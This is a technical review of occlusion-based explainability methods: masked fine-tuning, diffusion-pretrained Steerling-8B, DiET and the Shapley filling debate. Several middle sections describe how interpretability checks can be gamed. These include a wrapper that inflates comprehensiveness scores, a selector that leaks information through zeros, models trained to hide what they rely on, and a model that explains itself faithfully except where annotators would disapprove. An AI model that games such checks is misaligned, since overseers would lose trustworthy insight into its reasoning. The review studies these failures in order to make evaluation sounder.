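Madsen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods, here leave-one-out and beam search, are consistently the most faithful. The SST2 results support this, but the bAbI-2 results hardly do, and "consistently" is too strong for the unsigned methods. On bAbI-2, unsigned leave-one-out ties with the plain gradient and is slightly behind integrated gradients, and the signed versions of leave-one-out and integrated gradients also tie. This may be a ceiling effect, because a few words seem to decide most bAbI-2 answers and almost any reasonable method finds them. A ceiling can't explain the result on Anemia, a set of hospital records, where the plain gradient scored 62.1 and unsigned leave-one-out scored 49.2.

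### Occlusion methods on an occlusion metric

The metric favours occlusion methods even where they win clearly. Leave-one-out and the erasure curve measure nearly the same thing, since both mask tokens and record how much the model's output degrades, and the researchers recompute the attribution after masking each additional 10 percent of tokens.

Beam search goes further and optimizes the metric directly. It builds an order for masking the tokens one at a time, keeping the ten orders that do the most damage at each stage. Its lead on SST2 mainly shows that the search works. It doesn't always find the best order, since signed leave-one-out beats it on BoolQ by 323.1 to 261.4.

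Supporters reasonably reply that the metric isn't biased, because it measures what they mean by importance. Madsen and colleagues define an important token as one whose removal makes performance worse than the removal of random tokens does, so a method that measures the effect of removal should score best. But then the result follows largely from the definition, and it can't also be evidence that the definition captures what the model relies on when it reads the whole text.

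They also did not compare faithfulness with and without masked fine-tuning. They explain that masked text is out of distribution for an ordinary model, so the metric would be invalid there. This is consistent, but it means they can't use their own metric to test their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. They report that gradient methods score higher than under an older procedure that retrains the model on masked data (40.4 against 26.1 for the plain gradient on SST2), though they call the comparison imperfect. For leave-one-out and beam search, the claim rests mainly on the theoretical argument that fine-tuning has made masks familiar to the model.

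A developer also has to adopt the method before deployment, because someone who masks and fine-tunes a finished model will be explaining the new version, not the original. Madsen and colleagues state this clearly. They see an advantage over retraining-based tests in being able to measure the same model that people use.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, compared training on masked images with ordinary training. They trained ResNets on three image collections and set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches. With masking, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 74.7 percent on ImageNet, from 83.5 to 81.5 percent on Food101 (photographs of dishes), and from 93.0 to 92.7 percent on CIFAR-10 (very small pictures).

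They graded an attribution by hiding pixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and taking the area between the two curves, where larger is better. On Food101, signed integrated gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7, while a random ranking stayed at zero. Unsigned methods gained much less: integrated gradients rose from 22.6 to 29.4, and the best of them, a version of SmoothGrad, barely changed (31.2 to 31.3). The training therefore affected the scores unevenly, and it moved signed integrated gradients from below the unsigned version to above it.

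The curves suggest why. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the model's answer, so hiding such pixels should strengthen the answer. When they were hidden, the output for the original class rose at first on the network with masked training but fell immediately on the ordinary network. Brocki and Chung think that damage from the blank pixels had obscured a real effect. This is the best evidence here that masked training can reveal something an ordinary check misses, although the two networks are different models and the training may also have changed how the network uses individual pixels.

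The benefit depended on the kind of mask. The researchers also trained networks with random erasing, an older technique that blanks out a rectangle in each picture, and found no initial rise. Training on large rectangles apparently doesn't make scattered blank pixels familiar to a network. The researchers also expect their own method to protect only against random perturbations, and pixels selected with an attribution method aren't random. They did not test this statistically, as was done in masked fine-tuning.

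Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a model to choose the masks as well. One network produces a mask from the picture, and a classifier learns to label both the masked and the intact picture. Noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the picture fills the hidden areas. A penalty keeps the masks from revealing the whole picture, and an invariance objective trains the classifier to represent both versions similarly.

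The accuracy figures for the five classification tasks were:

| Task | Ordinary classifier (%) | Trained with masks, intact picture (%) | Trained with masks, masked picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

Formby and colleagues also used the masks to rank pixels by their importance to the classifier's decisions on intact pictures. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the insertion scores were practically equal, at 57.46 for the masks and 57.20 for ordinary occlusion, and the masks had a modest advantage on deletion, at 16.01 against 18.66. This was a trained check, because the test filled hidden pixels with the same kind of noise as the training.

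When the classifier sees only the masked picture, the visible areas were enough for its prediction. The researchers caution that this doesn't identify everything the classifier used on the intact picture. The claim that the visible areas were enough also needs qualifying, because the mask network sees the whole picture first, so the shape of its mask could carry information about the class.

### Building the mask into pretraining

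Masked fine-tuning teaches an already trained language model to handle masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns this from the start. The model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Training divides text into blocks, draws a separate masking rate between 0 and 100 percent for each, and trains the model to fill in the missing tokens.

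The mask token therefore becomes what the researchers call a trained absence baseline, a learned representation of having no information at a position. They expect this to work better than fine-tuning, which has to reorganise representations the model has already formed. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so masked training is at least practical at this scale.

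Their most useful contribution to the debate is a definition of faithfulness with two separate conditions. Validity requires that the model has trained on the kind of change the tester makes. Agreement requires that an attribution correctly predicts the effect of the change, within a tolerance ξ:

|measured change in output − change predicted from the attribution| ≤ ξ

The tester has to make the prediction from the attribution scores alone, before running the model on the altered input. Training on masks directly addresses the complaint about black squares and unfamiliar mask tokens, which concerns validity. Agreement is a further condition, and a model can have validity without it.

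One example is the film review in which either sentence alone is enough. Even if the model has trained on every combination of hidden sentences, both leave-one-out scores are zero, so their sum predicts no change when both sentences are hidden, but the measured change is 0.4. More masked training wouldn't help, because the model's answers are already right. The attribution fails because it leaves out the overlap between the two sentences.

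Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs sometimes overlook this distinction. They list masked fine-tuned models as an example of models that are "inherently interpretable" with respect to their input, though their own definition of that term requires agreement and several other conditions. Their only stated reason is that masks are in distribution, which establishes only validity.

The same gap affects how Steerling-8B explains its own outputs. The researchers define the importance of an input token as its leave-one-out score, with the mask as the baseline. In practice they use integrated gradients, taking small steps from the mask token's embedding (its numerical representation) to that of the real token:

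score of a token = average over the steps of (token embedding − mask embedding) · (gradient of the output score)

Starting from a learned mask is probably better than starting from zeros, which would mean nothing to the model. However, the researchers describe the route as "a path of states the model was trained on", which is true only of its two ends. The model was trained on whole tokens and whole masks, never on a token that is 40 percent of the way to being masked. The gradients between the ends therefore come from inputs that the validity condition doesn't cover.

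A token's integrated gradients score can also differ from the effect of masking that token alone, because the method usually moves all the tokens together, so that the scores add up to the effect of masking the entire input. The researchers themselves criticise gradient methods, including integrated gradients, for measuring small local changes when people want to know the effect of removing a whole word.

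As evidence, they show one passage that Steerling-8B generated, with the influential words of the prompt shaded. They don't report how well the scores predict the effect of masking those words. Next to the passage, they show the training texts that most resemble it, and they state that this measures similarity, not cause.

The same example also ranks the concepts behind the passage, and the case for agreement is much stronger there. Steerling-8B breaks its internal state into a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder before it computes the output. Removing one concept's contribution at that point changes the output score by exactly that contribution, because of how the researchers built the model. All four of their interpretability measures concern this part of the model, so they don't test whether the input scores are right.

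Testing whether attributions to input tokens agree with the effects of masking would take little compute. A tester could choose sets of words, use the attribution to predict how much masking them should change the output score, then mask them and compare. On an ordinary model, a mismatch would be hard to interpret because either the attribution or the unfamiliar mask could be the cause. On Steerling-8B, or a model with masked fine-tuning, the attribution would be the most likely cause.

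## The view that a check stops measuring once it is a training target

Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning reward a model for labelling masked inputs correctly. A sensitivity objective instead rewards the contrast that an occlusion check measures. Critics of training on a check think we learn little from the check afterward, because the model can raise its score without changing how it handles ordinary inputs.

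*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slow version of this problem. Researchers validate a score on existing systems, developers then build new systems mainly to raise it, and the relation the researchers found between the score and what it is meant to measure may not hold for the new systems. Training directly on an occlusion score could have the same effect within a single training run.

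### Why masked outputs are free to vary

The argument starts from the premise that an occlusion score depends on outputs for masked inputs. This follows from the definitions of the scores.

The next premise is that masked inputs are recognisably different from intact ones. Film reviews don't contain mask tokens, and photographs rarely contain perfectly black squares. This premise is less certain than the first because it depends on what fills the masked area. Zhu and colleagues found that a detector of unfamiliar images did much worse on pictures filled in by a diffusion model than on ordinary deletion images.

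The last premise is that a flexible model can learn one behaviour for intact inputs and another for masked ones. The ordinary training loss L(f(x), y) contains no masked inputs, so it doesn't constrain f(x′) directly. If a developer adds the sensitivity term −γ · D(f(x), f(x′)), the model can lower this term by relying more on the hidden part when processing intact inputs, which is what the developer wants. It can also lower the term by changing only f(x′).

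This premise is false for some simple models. In a linear model with a filler of zero, a larger fall in the output under occlusion requires a larger weight, which generally changes the outputs on intact inputs too. Large neural networks have far more capacity to treat occluded and intact inputs differently.

If all three premises hold, training could improve the score without changing anything on intact inputs. Most of the disagreement is about whether ordinary training would do this.

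### The film review after training

In the two-sentence film review example, suppose that training lowers the confidence on A alone from 0.8 to 0.1. The other values stay at 0.9 for the complete review, 0.6 for B alone and 0.5 for neither sentence.

The leave-one-out score of A is still 0.3, but the score of B rises from 0.1 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so B outranks A. The other scores reverse as well:

| Score | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after | Better |
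|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | higher |
| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | lower |
| Deletion | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | lower |
| Insertion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 | higher |

All four scores changed because of the same altered output, so their agreement is not a good reason for a tester to trust them. Averaging over combinations of sentences doesn't help either. The Shapley value fell from 0.3 to −0.05 for A and rose from 0.1 to 0.45 for B, so A now appears to count slightly against the answer.

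The example also shows why the filler matters. If the tester deletes B, an ordinary one-sentence review remains. A classifier that gave it a confidence of 0.1 would probably also misclassify real short reviews, and a test on intact reviews would reveal the error. The change leaves accuracy on intact reviews unaffected only if the classifier can distinguish a shortened review from one that was always short, which is easy when mask tokens replace B.

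### How far the scores can move

To measure how large this effect can be, Hsia and colleagues tested their wrapper, which changes a classifier's answers only on masked texts, on five of the ERASER datasets: film reviews, BoolQ, reports of medical trials (Evidence Inference), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and fact-checking (FEVER). Each explanation was either the 10 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest or a set of random tokens.

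| Dataset and explanation | F1, original | F1, with wrapper | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 58.4 | 58.4 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 71.4 | 71.0 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| MultiRC, random tokens | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The premise that masked inputs are recognisable held up well here. The wrapper classified an average of 99 percent of intact texts as intact across datasets and explanation methods. It misclassified the rest as masked, which is probably why F1 fell on MultiRC and FEVER, by at most 1.5 points.

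The results for random tokens are the most damaging, because nobody would expect a random highlight to be faithful. On MultiRC, random tokens scored 0.75 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.31 without it. The random-token score of 0.65 on film reviews may be a mistake, because the published random-token scores are identical for film reviews and BoolQ, and those for film reviews don't match the researchers' plotted confidences.

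Sufficiency improved much less than comprehensiveness on film reviews, by an average of 0.05 compared with 0.59. Hsia and colleagues attribute this to how much room each score had to improve. If the classifier's confidence on the intact text is c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c, and sufficiency can improve on c by at most 1 − c. The original classifier's average confidence was 77.7 percent after the highlighted words were removed, so it could fall a long way. Its confidence on the highlighted words alone was already 85.8 percent, so it had little room to rise. How much a trained check improves may therefore depend mostly on how far the score could move, which has little to do with the quality of the explanation.

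The researchers also raised scores from a separately trained evaluator model, so the weakness isn't confined to tests that query the original classifier. They acknowledge that the wrapper may fail when masked texts look like ordinary ones, and that they did not test image models.

### Whether ordinary training would do this

An obvious reply is that somebody built the wrapper on purpose, since no developer would accidentally add a separate component for recognising masked texts. Hsia and colleagues have shown that a model can have high scores and unchanged explanations, but not that training tends to produce such a model.

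A partial answer is that a benchmark should be designed so that people can't get close to the maximum score without making real improvements. People who tried to lower error rates on ImageNet, for example, had to make real advances in computer vision, whatever their motives. A benchmark that doesn't meet this standard is flawed even if nobody has yet abused it. The standard seems right for a public leaderboard, but it is less relevant to a developer who wants to know what one training run did.

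The developer's motives matter too. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, even the possibility of deception is a serious problem, because the party that provides the explanation has a reason to deceive. Researchers have trained models so that explanation methods no longer show what the models rely on.

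Occlusion training doesn't fit neatly into either category. The developer may sincerely want the model to use the right evidence, but the optimiser favours any change that improves the objective. The outcome then depends on how easily training finds the unwanted solution.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) provide some evidence in *Hide&Seek* that it can find one without help. They studied systems in which one network, the selector, chooses which features of an input to reveal, and another, the predictor, makes a prediction from them. Developers train the two together to predict well while revealing as few features as possible, and the revealed features serve as the explanation. Some of these systems set each hidden feature to zero.

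They give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cold weather and iced drink sales in warm weather. Temperature always matters because it determines which sales to count. But the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that position means "warm". Predictions stay accurate, and the explanation for every warm day is shorter because it leaves out temperature.

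Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 features, one of which played the role of temperature. In theory, a system could leave that feature out of half of its explanations without losing accuracy, and INVASE, an existing system trained in this way, identified it as important only about 51 percent of the time. INVASE found between 83 and 90 percent of the important features on the three datasets, and adding the missing feature back would have raised this to at least 99.8 percent.

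Another system, L2X, identified the feature about 58 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence because L2X also did badly on data with no such feature. Leaking information through the zeros may therefore not be the main cause of its errors.

INVASE's training objective favoured shorter explanations, and the networks learned to use the filler as a signal, which made shorter explanations possible. Nobody designed INVASE to hide anything, so this is fairly strong evidence against the reply that the problem arises only when someone builds it in deliberately. The result isn't a direct test of occlusion training, because INVASE trains the selector that produces the explanation along with the predictor, and a sensitivity objective usually has no selector that could send such a signal.

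A similar dispute concerns training on a model's internal states. Critics want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that the tools can serve as an independent test afterward. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, replies that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, and that whether this breaks the tools is an empirical question. Nanda expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. The tool therefore needs to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if the model can also do well by learning what the developer intended, breaking the tool only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour.

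Under a sensitivity objective, a model that already uses the image may easily learn to depend on it a little more. A model that can answer most questions from the text alone gains less from changing how it processes the image, and may more easily learn to react to the mask. The risk of learning to react to the mask is therefore probably greatest for the models that most need the training.

### What true labels rule out

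A better reply from supporters of masked training is that their method constrains the model's outputs on masked inputs. Masked copies keep their true labels, so a strange output on one raises the training loss.

Suppose that 80 percent of reviews are positive when only A is visible. If the classifier gives A alone a confidence of p, its average cross-entropy loss on these masked copies is:

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

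This is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.50, and rises to 1.86 at p = 0.1. Masking augmentation would therefore strongly discourage the change that put B ahead of A. A sensitivity objective that hides B would encourage that change, because the fall in confidence would grow from 0.1 to 0.8.

Results from Ellinson and colleagues also support this reply. REAL-x first trains its predictor on randomly masked inputs with their true labels, then trains the selector. It identified the temperature-like feature every time. The predictor had already learned what a zero meant, so the selector couldn't give it a new meaning.

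But a developer may want to use both kinds of training, and true labels then resist the distortion without preventing it. Let the sensitivity term be the fall in confidence when B disappears, with γ = 1, and assume that the confidence on the complete review stays at 0.9. The loss on the masked copies becomes:

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p) − (0.9 − p)

The minimum is now at p = 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. B's leave-one-out score rises from 0.1 to 0.35, slightly above A's 0.3, even though the classifier is still training on true labels.

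If the developer hides A as often as B, and 60 percent of reviews are positive when only B is visible, the confidence on B alone falls from 0.6 to 0.37. A then scores 0.53 and B 0.35. The ranking is correct again, but both scores are much higher than before, so a developer comparing them with the old scores might conclude that the classifier had learned to rely more on both sentences. A smaller γ would reduce the distortion.

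True labels also constrain the model only on masks similar to those in training, so it isn't trained to respond sensibly to other fillers. Another solution is to make masked inputs impossible to recognise, which removes the second premise. Ellinson and colleagues show that the leak can't occur if the altered inputs have the same distribution as real ones. This requires drawing each replacement from the values that are plausible given the visible features, which is difficult, so their system draws each replacement independently from that feature's usual values. A predictor could in principle detect implausible combinations, but the system still identified the temperature-like feature more than 99.4 percent of the time when the features were highly correlated. It is unclear whether this would work as well for photographs, where independently drawn pixels look like noise.

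### Optimising the explanation or the model

Hase and colleagues write that developers should be "comfortable optimizing" comprehensiveness and sufficiency once a model has had Counterfactual Training. They optimise the explanation by searching for the set of words with the best score while the model stays fixed, whereas critics object to training the model on the score.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether even this kind of optimisation runs into Goodhart's law. Using a finished classifier of film-review sentences, they searched for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. As expected, the search beat LIME on comprehensiveness, by 0.740 to 0.682. It also needed to remove fewer words than any other method to change the classifier's decision (25.2 percent of the sentence, against 28.1 percent for LIME),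 although it had not optimised this measure. It was close to LIME or somewhat worse on two other measures, and did about as well as existing methods on words the researchers had planted in the data.

Zhou and Shah say their findings "largely dispel every concern" about optimising the scores. This is a bit strong given the mixed results, but they found no sign that the search had produced good scores and bad explanations. Their result doesn't carry over to training, because their classifier was fixed and its outputs on masked sentences couldn't change to suit the score. Goodhart's law is a much greater threat when the optimiser can alter the model the check is meant to measure.

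The threat increases when the developer also has other goals. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Its tests insert a word into a question instead of hiding one. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In the simplest version of the test, a model can score perfectly by repeating the whole question in its explanation.

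To define this weakness, they call a score α-gameable if a model can reach α even when what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what affected its answers. The simple test is 1-gameable, the worst possible result. A version that measures the correlation between mentions and effects is at most 0-gameable, because repeating everything produces no correlation. Comprehensiveness does badly by a similar standard, since random highlights reached 0.75 in the experiment by Hsia and colleagues.

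Even the better version could fail as a training target. Siegel and colleagues note that their test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model could learn to mention only those. They worry particularly about developers who optimise faithfulness together with other metrics. If one of those metrics is human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when annotators would disapprove of its real reasons. It could then score well on average while its explanations failed in the cases that matter most for oversight.

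Occlusion training also optimises more than one objective at once, usually accuracy and a score on masked inputs. The accuracy term limits how much the outputs on intact inputs can change, so more of the change happens in the outputs on masked inputs. Perception losses can still make training collapse, so the accuracy term doesn't always protect even ordinary performance.

Some developers now look for signs of gaming during training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tracks the length of explanations and how many of their words come from the prompt, since a sudden rise in copying could mean the model has found a shortcut. It also tests the trained models on two datasets not used in training. New datasets can show that a model hasn't just memorised its training examples, but the check is still the one the model was trained on. A model that has learned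 to react to a particular mask will probably react to it on new data too.

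## Whether occlusion scores still describe how the model handles intact inputs

Training on masked inputs with their true labels penalizes a model for producing strange outputs on those inputs that serve only to raise its occlusion score. Even if this training works perfectly, the score could accurately measure something other than what the model uses when it receives the whole input.

### What perfect training would produce

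Covert and colleagues worked out what a model learns from masking augmentation in the ideal case. The model receives the masked input together with a list that marks which parts are visible, so it can't mistake a blank for a real value. The developer picks the masks without regard to the input or its label. The average loss then splits into a separate term for each mask m:

average loss = sum over all masks m of P(m) × (average loss on inputs masked with m)

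A flexible enough model can minimise each term separately, as if it were a different model for every mask. With cross-entropy loss, the best output under each mask is the probability of the label y given the visible parts. With squared error, it is the average outcome given the visible parts, a result that *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to explain the behaviour of trained agents. Putting the cross-entropy result into the simplest occlusion score gives:

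leave-one-out score of part i = P(y | x) − P(y | x without i)

This is how much part i adds to what can be inferred about the label from the other parts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the network, so two perfectly trained networks would get the same scores on every input, even if they processed intact inputs differently.

Real training only approximates this. If a developer hides each of 20 parts with probability 0.5, the mask that hides only part i comes up about once in a million copies. Covert and colleagues instead draw the number of visible parts first and then choose the parts, which raises the frequency to one in 420. Rare masks can be a problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, made some of its errors because tables with whole columns missing were rare in its training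 data.

### Two copies of the same evidence

Suppose every film review states its star rating in the headline and repeats it in the last line. A classifier uses the headline rating when it is visible and the last-line rating otherwise. Its confidence in "positive" is 0.9 when a positive review is intact or has one rating hidden, and 0.5 when both are hidden. These values are correct given the visible text, so more masked training wouldn't change them.

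The leave-one-out score of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although A is the only part the classifier uses on the intact review. The Shapley value is no more accurate, since it gives A and B 0.2 each, and half the credit therefore goes to B, which the classifier ignores. A second classifier that reads B first, and a third that averages the two, would produce the same four confidences and therefore the same scores.

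Deletion and insertion curves can't distinguish these classifiers either. Formby and colleagues used them to test whether their masks explain predictions on intact pictures, but every point on both curves except the intact endpoint is the model's output on a masked input. In the review example, the curves are identical whether the tester ranks A or B first.

A tester could tell the two classifiers apart by changing the headline to one star and leaving five stars in the last line. Only the classifier that reads the headline would change its answer. No real review contradicts itself like this, so the edited review is also an unfamiliar input, though less so than an image partly covered by a black square.

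The zero for A is still correct in a narrower sense, because hiding the headline would make no difference. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs always define faithfulness relative to a particular family of changes. For the family "hide one part", the zero scores meet both conditions of the definition, because the model has trained on such changes and the scores predict their effects exactly. The scores would fail for the family "replace one rating with another". A developer who reports that an attribution is faithful should therefore name the changes it is faithful to.

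Redundancy like this is common. An animal's head or body alone can identify it, and a negative review usually contains several complaints. Covert and colleagues note that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even if the group matters a great deal.

### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute over Shapley values predates most occlusion training. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in hidden features, both of which average the model's output over many possible values. The observational method draws values that are plausible given the visible features, while the interventional method draws them regardless of what is visible.

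For the classifier that reads the headline, hiding A under the observational method changes nothing, because the last line shows what A must have been. The interventional method replaces A's rating with one from a random review. If half of all reviews are positive, the average confidence falls to 0.5, so A scores 0.4 and B scores zero. These scores correctly identify what the classifier reads. Masking augmentation gives the same result as the observational method.

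The main complaint about observational values is that they can credit features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index still received some credit under observational values, because it is correlated with the features in the model, but none under interventional values.

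Whether that is an error depends on the purpose. A lender might remove a sensitive feature such as ethnicity from a model that can still infer it from other features. Observational values can reveal this, which is an advantage, although Chen and colleagues point out that a simple correlation analysis could too.

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the method by application, and give one example for each. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. They set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures.

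In the other example, researchers want to learn about biology rather than the particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. They found more of the 40 genes with observational values than with interventional values, because observational values spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out.

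Changing the model can give a similar benefit. Interventional values also identified more of the genes when the model was Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the observational values took six hours. Training can therefore make a model use correlated features that it previously ignored, and an explanation that credits them would then be true to the model as well.

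Papers from 2026 still disagree about the observational and interventional methods. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the observational method for finding which features carry information about the prediction in real data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the interventional method isolates the model's response but often queries the model on impossible combinations of values. Analysts in its study nevertheless rated a variant that draws every hidden feature independently highest for clarity. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that any errors in estimating which values occur together carry over into observational explanations.

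The interventional question seems closer to what someone wants to know when checking what a model relies on. Chen and colleagues also say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations. But supporters of masked training can fairly reply that if the deployed model will receive incomplete inputs, such as patient records with missing tests, its response to missing parts matters, and an occlusion score measures that response directly. This argument is much weaker for a model that will only see complete inputs.

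### What masking does to combined evidence

So far I have assumed that training with masking doesn't change how the model handles intact inputs. This is true in the ideal case because intact inputs have their own term in the loss. But if the model has limited capacity, or the filler looks like a real value, masking can change what the model learns for intact inputs.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, studied input dropout, which sets random input features to zero during training. Some evidence works only in combination, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". If each feature disappears with probability p, a term that needs k features survives intact with probability:

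(1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5, this is 50 percent for one feature, 25 percent for two, 12.5 percent for three and 6.25 percent for four. (The paper gives 12.5 percent for four features, but that is the figure for three.) The gradient updates for a combination shrink by the same factor, so the model learns combinations more slowly than single features. Stopping training early makes the difference larger.

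Lengerich and colleagues added k random numbers between 0 and 1 to newsgroup posts, and assigned a post to a new class only when all k numbers were above 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added number to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. More masking was therefore harmful when the label depended on more numbers together.

They also argue that more data can't remove the bias. A small example shows why this can be true. Let two features each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be 1 only if both features are 1. A developer hides each feature half of the time by setting it to 0. When the model receives (1, 0), the second feature is a hidden 1 in a third of cases, so the best output is 0.33. The model then also gives 0.33 for an intact (1, 0), where the right answer is 0. If half of the training copies are intact, the error falls to 0.14.

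A separate mask token removes this error. The model can learn 0 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (1, mask), and given enough capacity and training, masking no longer affects how it handles intact inputs. Masked fine-tuning comes fairly close to these conditions. It leaves half of the texts intact and varies the masking rate for the rest, so a four-word combination stays unmasked in 60 percent of the training texts, compared with 6.25 percent under constant masking at p = 0.5. This may help explain why masked fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy on intact text.

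A model can keep the same accuracy after masked fine-tuning but use different evidence. Madsen and colleagues describe masked fine-tuning as an objective that makes the model robust to missing information. One way to become robust is to rely on more of the available evidence at once.

Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan (2020), in *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation*, proved that this happens in linear regression. They replaced each feature with its average value with probability λ. With enough masked copies, the result is the same as training on the intact data with an added penalty of λ times:

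−n × (sum over pairs of different features j and k of the covariance of β_j x_j and β_k x_k)

Here n is the number of training examples and β_j is the weight on feature j. The penalty discourages contributions that cancel each other and rewards those that rise and fall together. Uncorrelated features add nothing to the penalty, so it doesn't change their weights.

In the earlier example of two identical features, each equal to the outcome and with an average of zero, ordinary regression fits perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1, including 1 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the only solution is 2/3 for each. A model that used only A now uses A and B equally, so an occlusion score that credits both is correct for the new model, though it would have been wrong for the old one. The new weights add up to 4/3, which makes predictions on intact inputs a third too large. This happens because the weights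 compensate for the copies in which one feature is missing, and the same weights apply to every copy.

Small details of the training procedure affect the result. Inverted dropout, the usual version in software libraries, scales up the visible features to compensate for the hidden ones. In the same example, training with it gives each feature a weight of 1/3, so predictions on intact inputs are a third too small.

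Liu and colleagues found the same trend in neural networks with up to ten hidden layers, trained on credit, income and customer data. A version of the penalty based on integrated gradients fell as they masked more features. They calculated the integrated gradients from the same average values they used to replace masked features, so this is weaker evidence about intact inputs than the proof for linear models. Accuracy also tended to fall as masking increased.

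### Distractor Erasure Tuning

Masking augmentation teaches a model to respond sensibly when any part of the input is missing, while an invariance objective teaches it to ignore the loss of irrelevant parts. The invariance objective therefore requires knowing which parts are irrelevant. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a method called Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) that finds them automatically.

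DiET starts with a copy f of a finished classifier f₀ and a mask for each training image that keeps every pixel. It then alternates between two steps. Let x′ be the image with everything outside the mask replaced by a uniform colour. The first step shrinks the mask while trying to preserve the output:

minimise (size of the mask) + λ₁ · |f(x) − f(x′)|

The second step holds the masks fixed and adjusts the classifier:

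minimise |f(x) − f(x′)| + λ₂ · |f₀(x) − f(x)|

The last term keeps the new classifier's outputs on intact images close to those of the original classifier. After several rounds, each image has a small mask that serves as the explanation, and the classifier gives nearly the same answer when everything outside the mask is painted over.

The theory behind DiET divides each image into a signal, which contains all the information about the label, and a distractor, which contains none. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the smallest mask that preserves the output is the true signal if the classifier makes the best possible predictions and is robust to the chosen filler, and if the signal is not redundant. The last condition excludes the review with two star ratings. One rating is enough to predict the label, but the other is also informative, so it can't count as a distractor.

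This definition of the right answer is based on the data rather than on any particular classifier. If camels usually stand on sand, the sand is part of the signal whether or not a given classifier uses it. The theorem connects the signal to the model only by assuming a perfect classifier, which uses all the available information.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on ResNet18 classifiers with three sets of images. Hard MNIST has a large digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and noise around it. The chest X-rays had a faint patch of noise added to every image labelled "normal". The third set was photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, in which dark hair was correlated with glasses. For the digits and X-rays, they knew the true signal and could measure its overlap with each explanation, where 1 is a perfect match:

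| Attribution method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

DiET also performed well when applied to classifiers trained to have misleading gradients. Its overlap on the X-rays was 0.631, while FullGrad's fell to 0.004.

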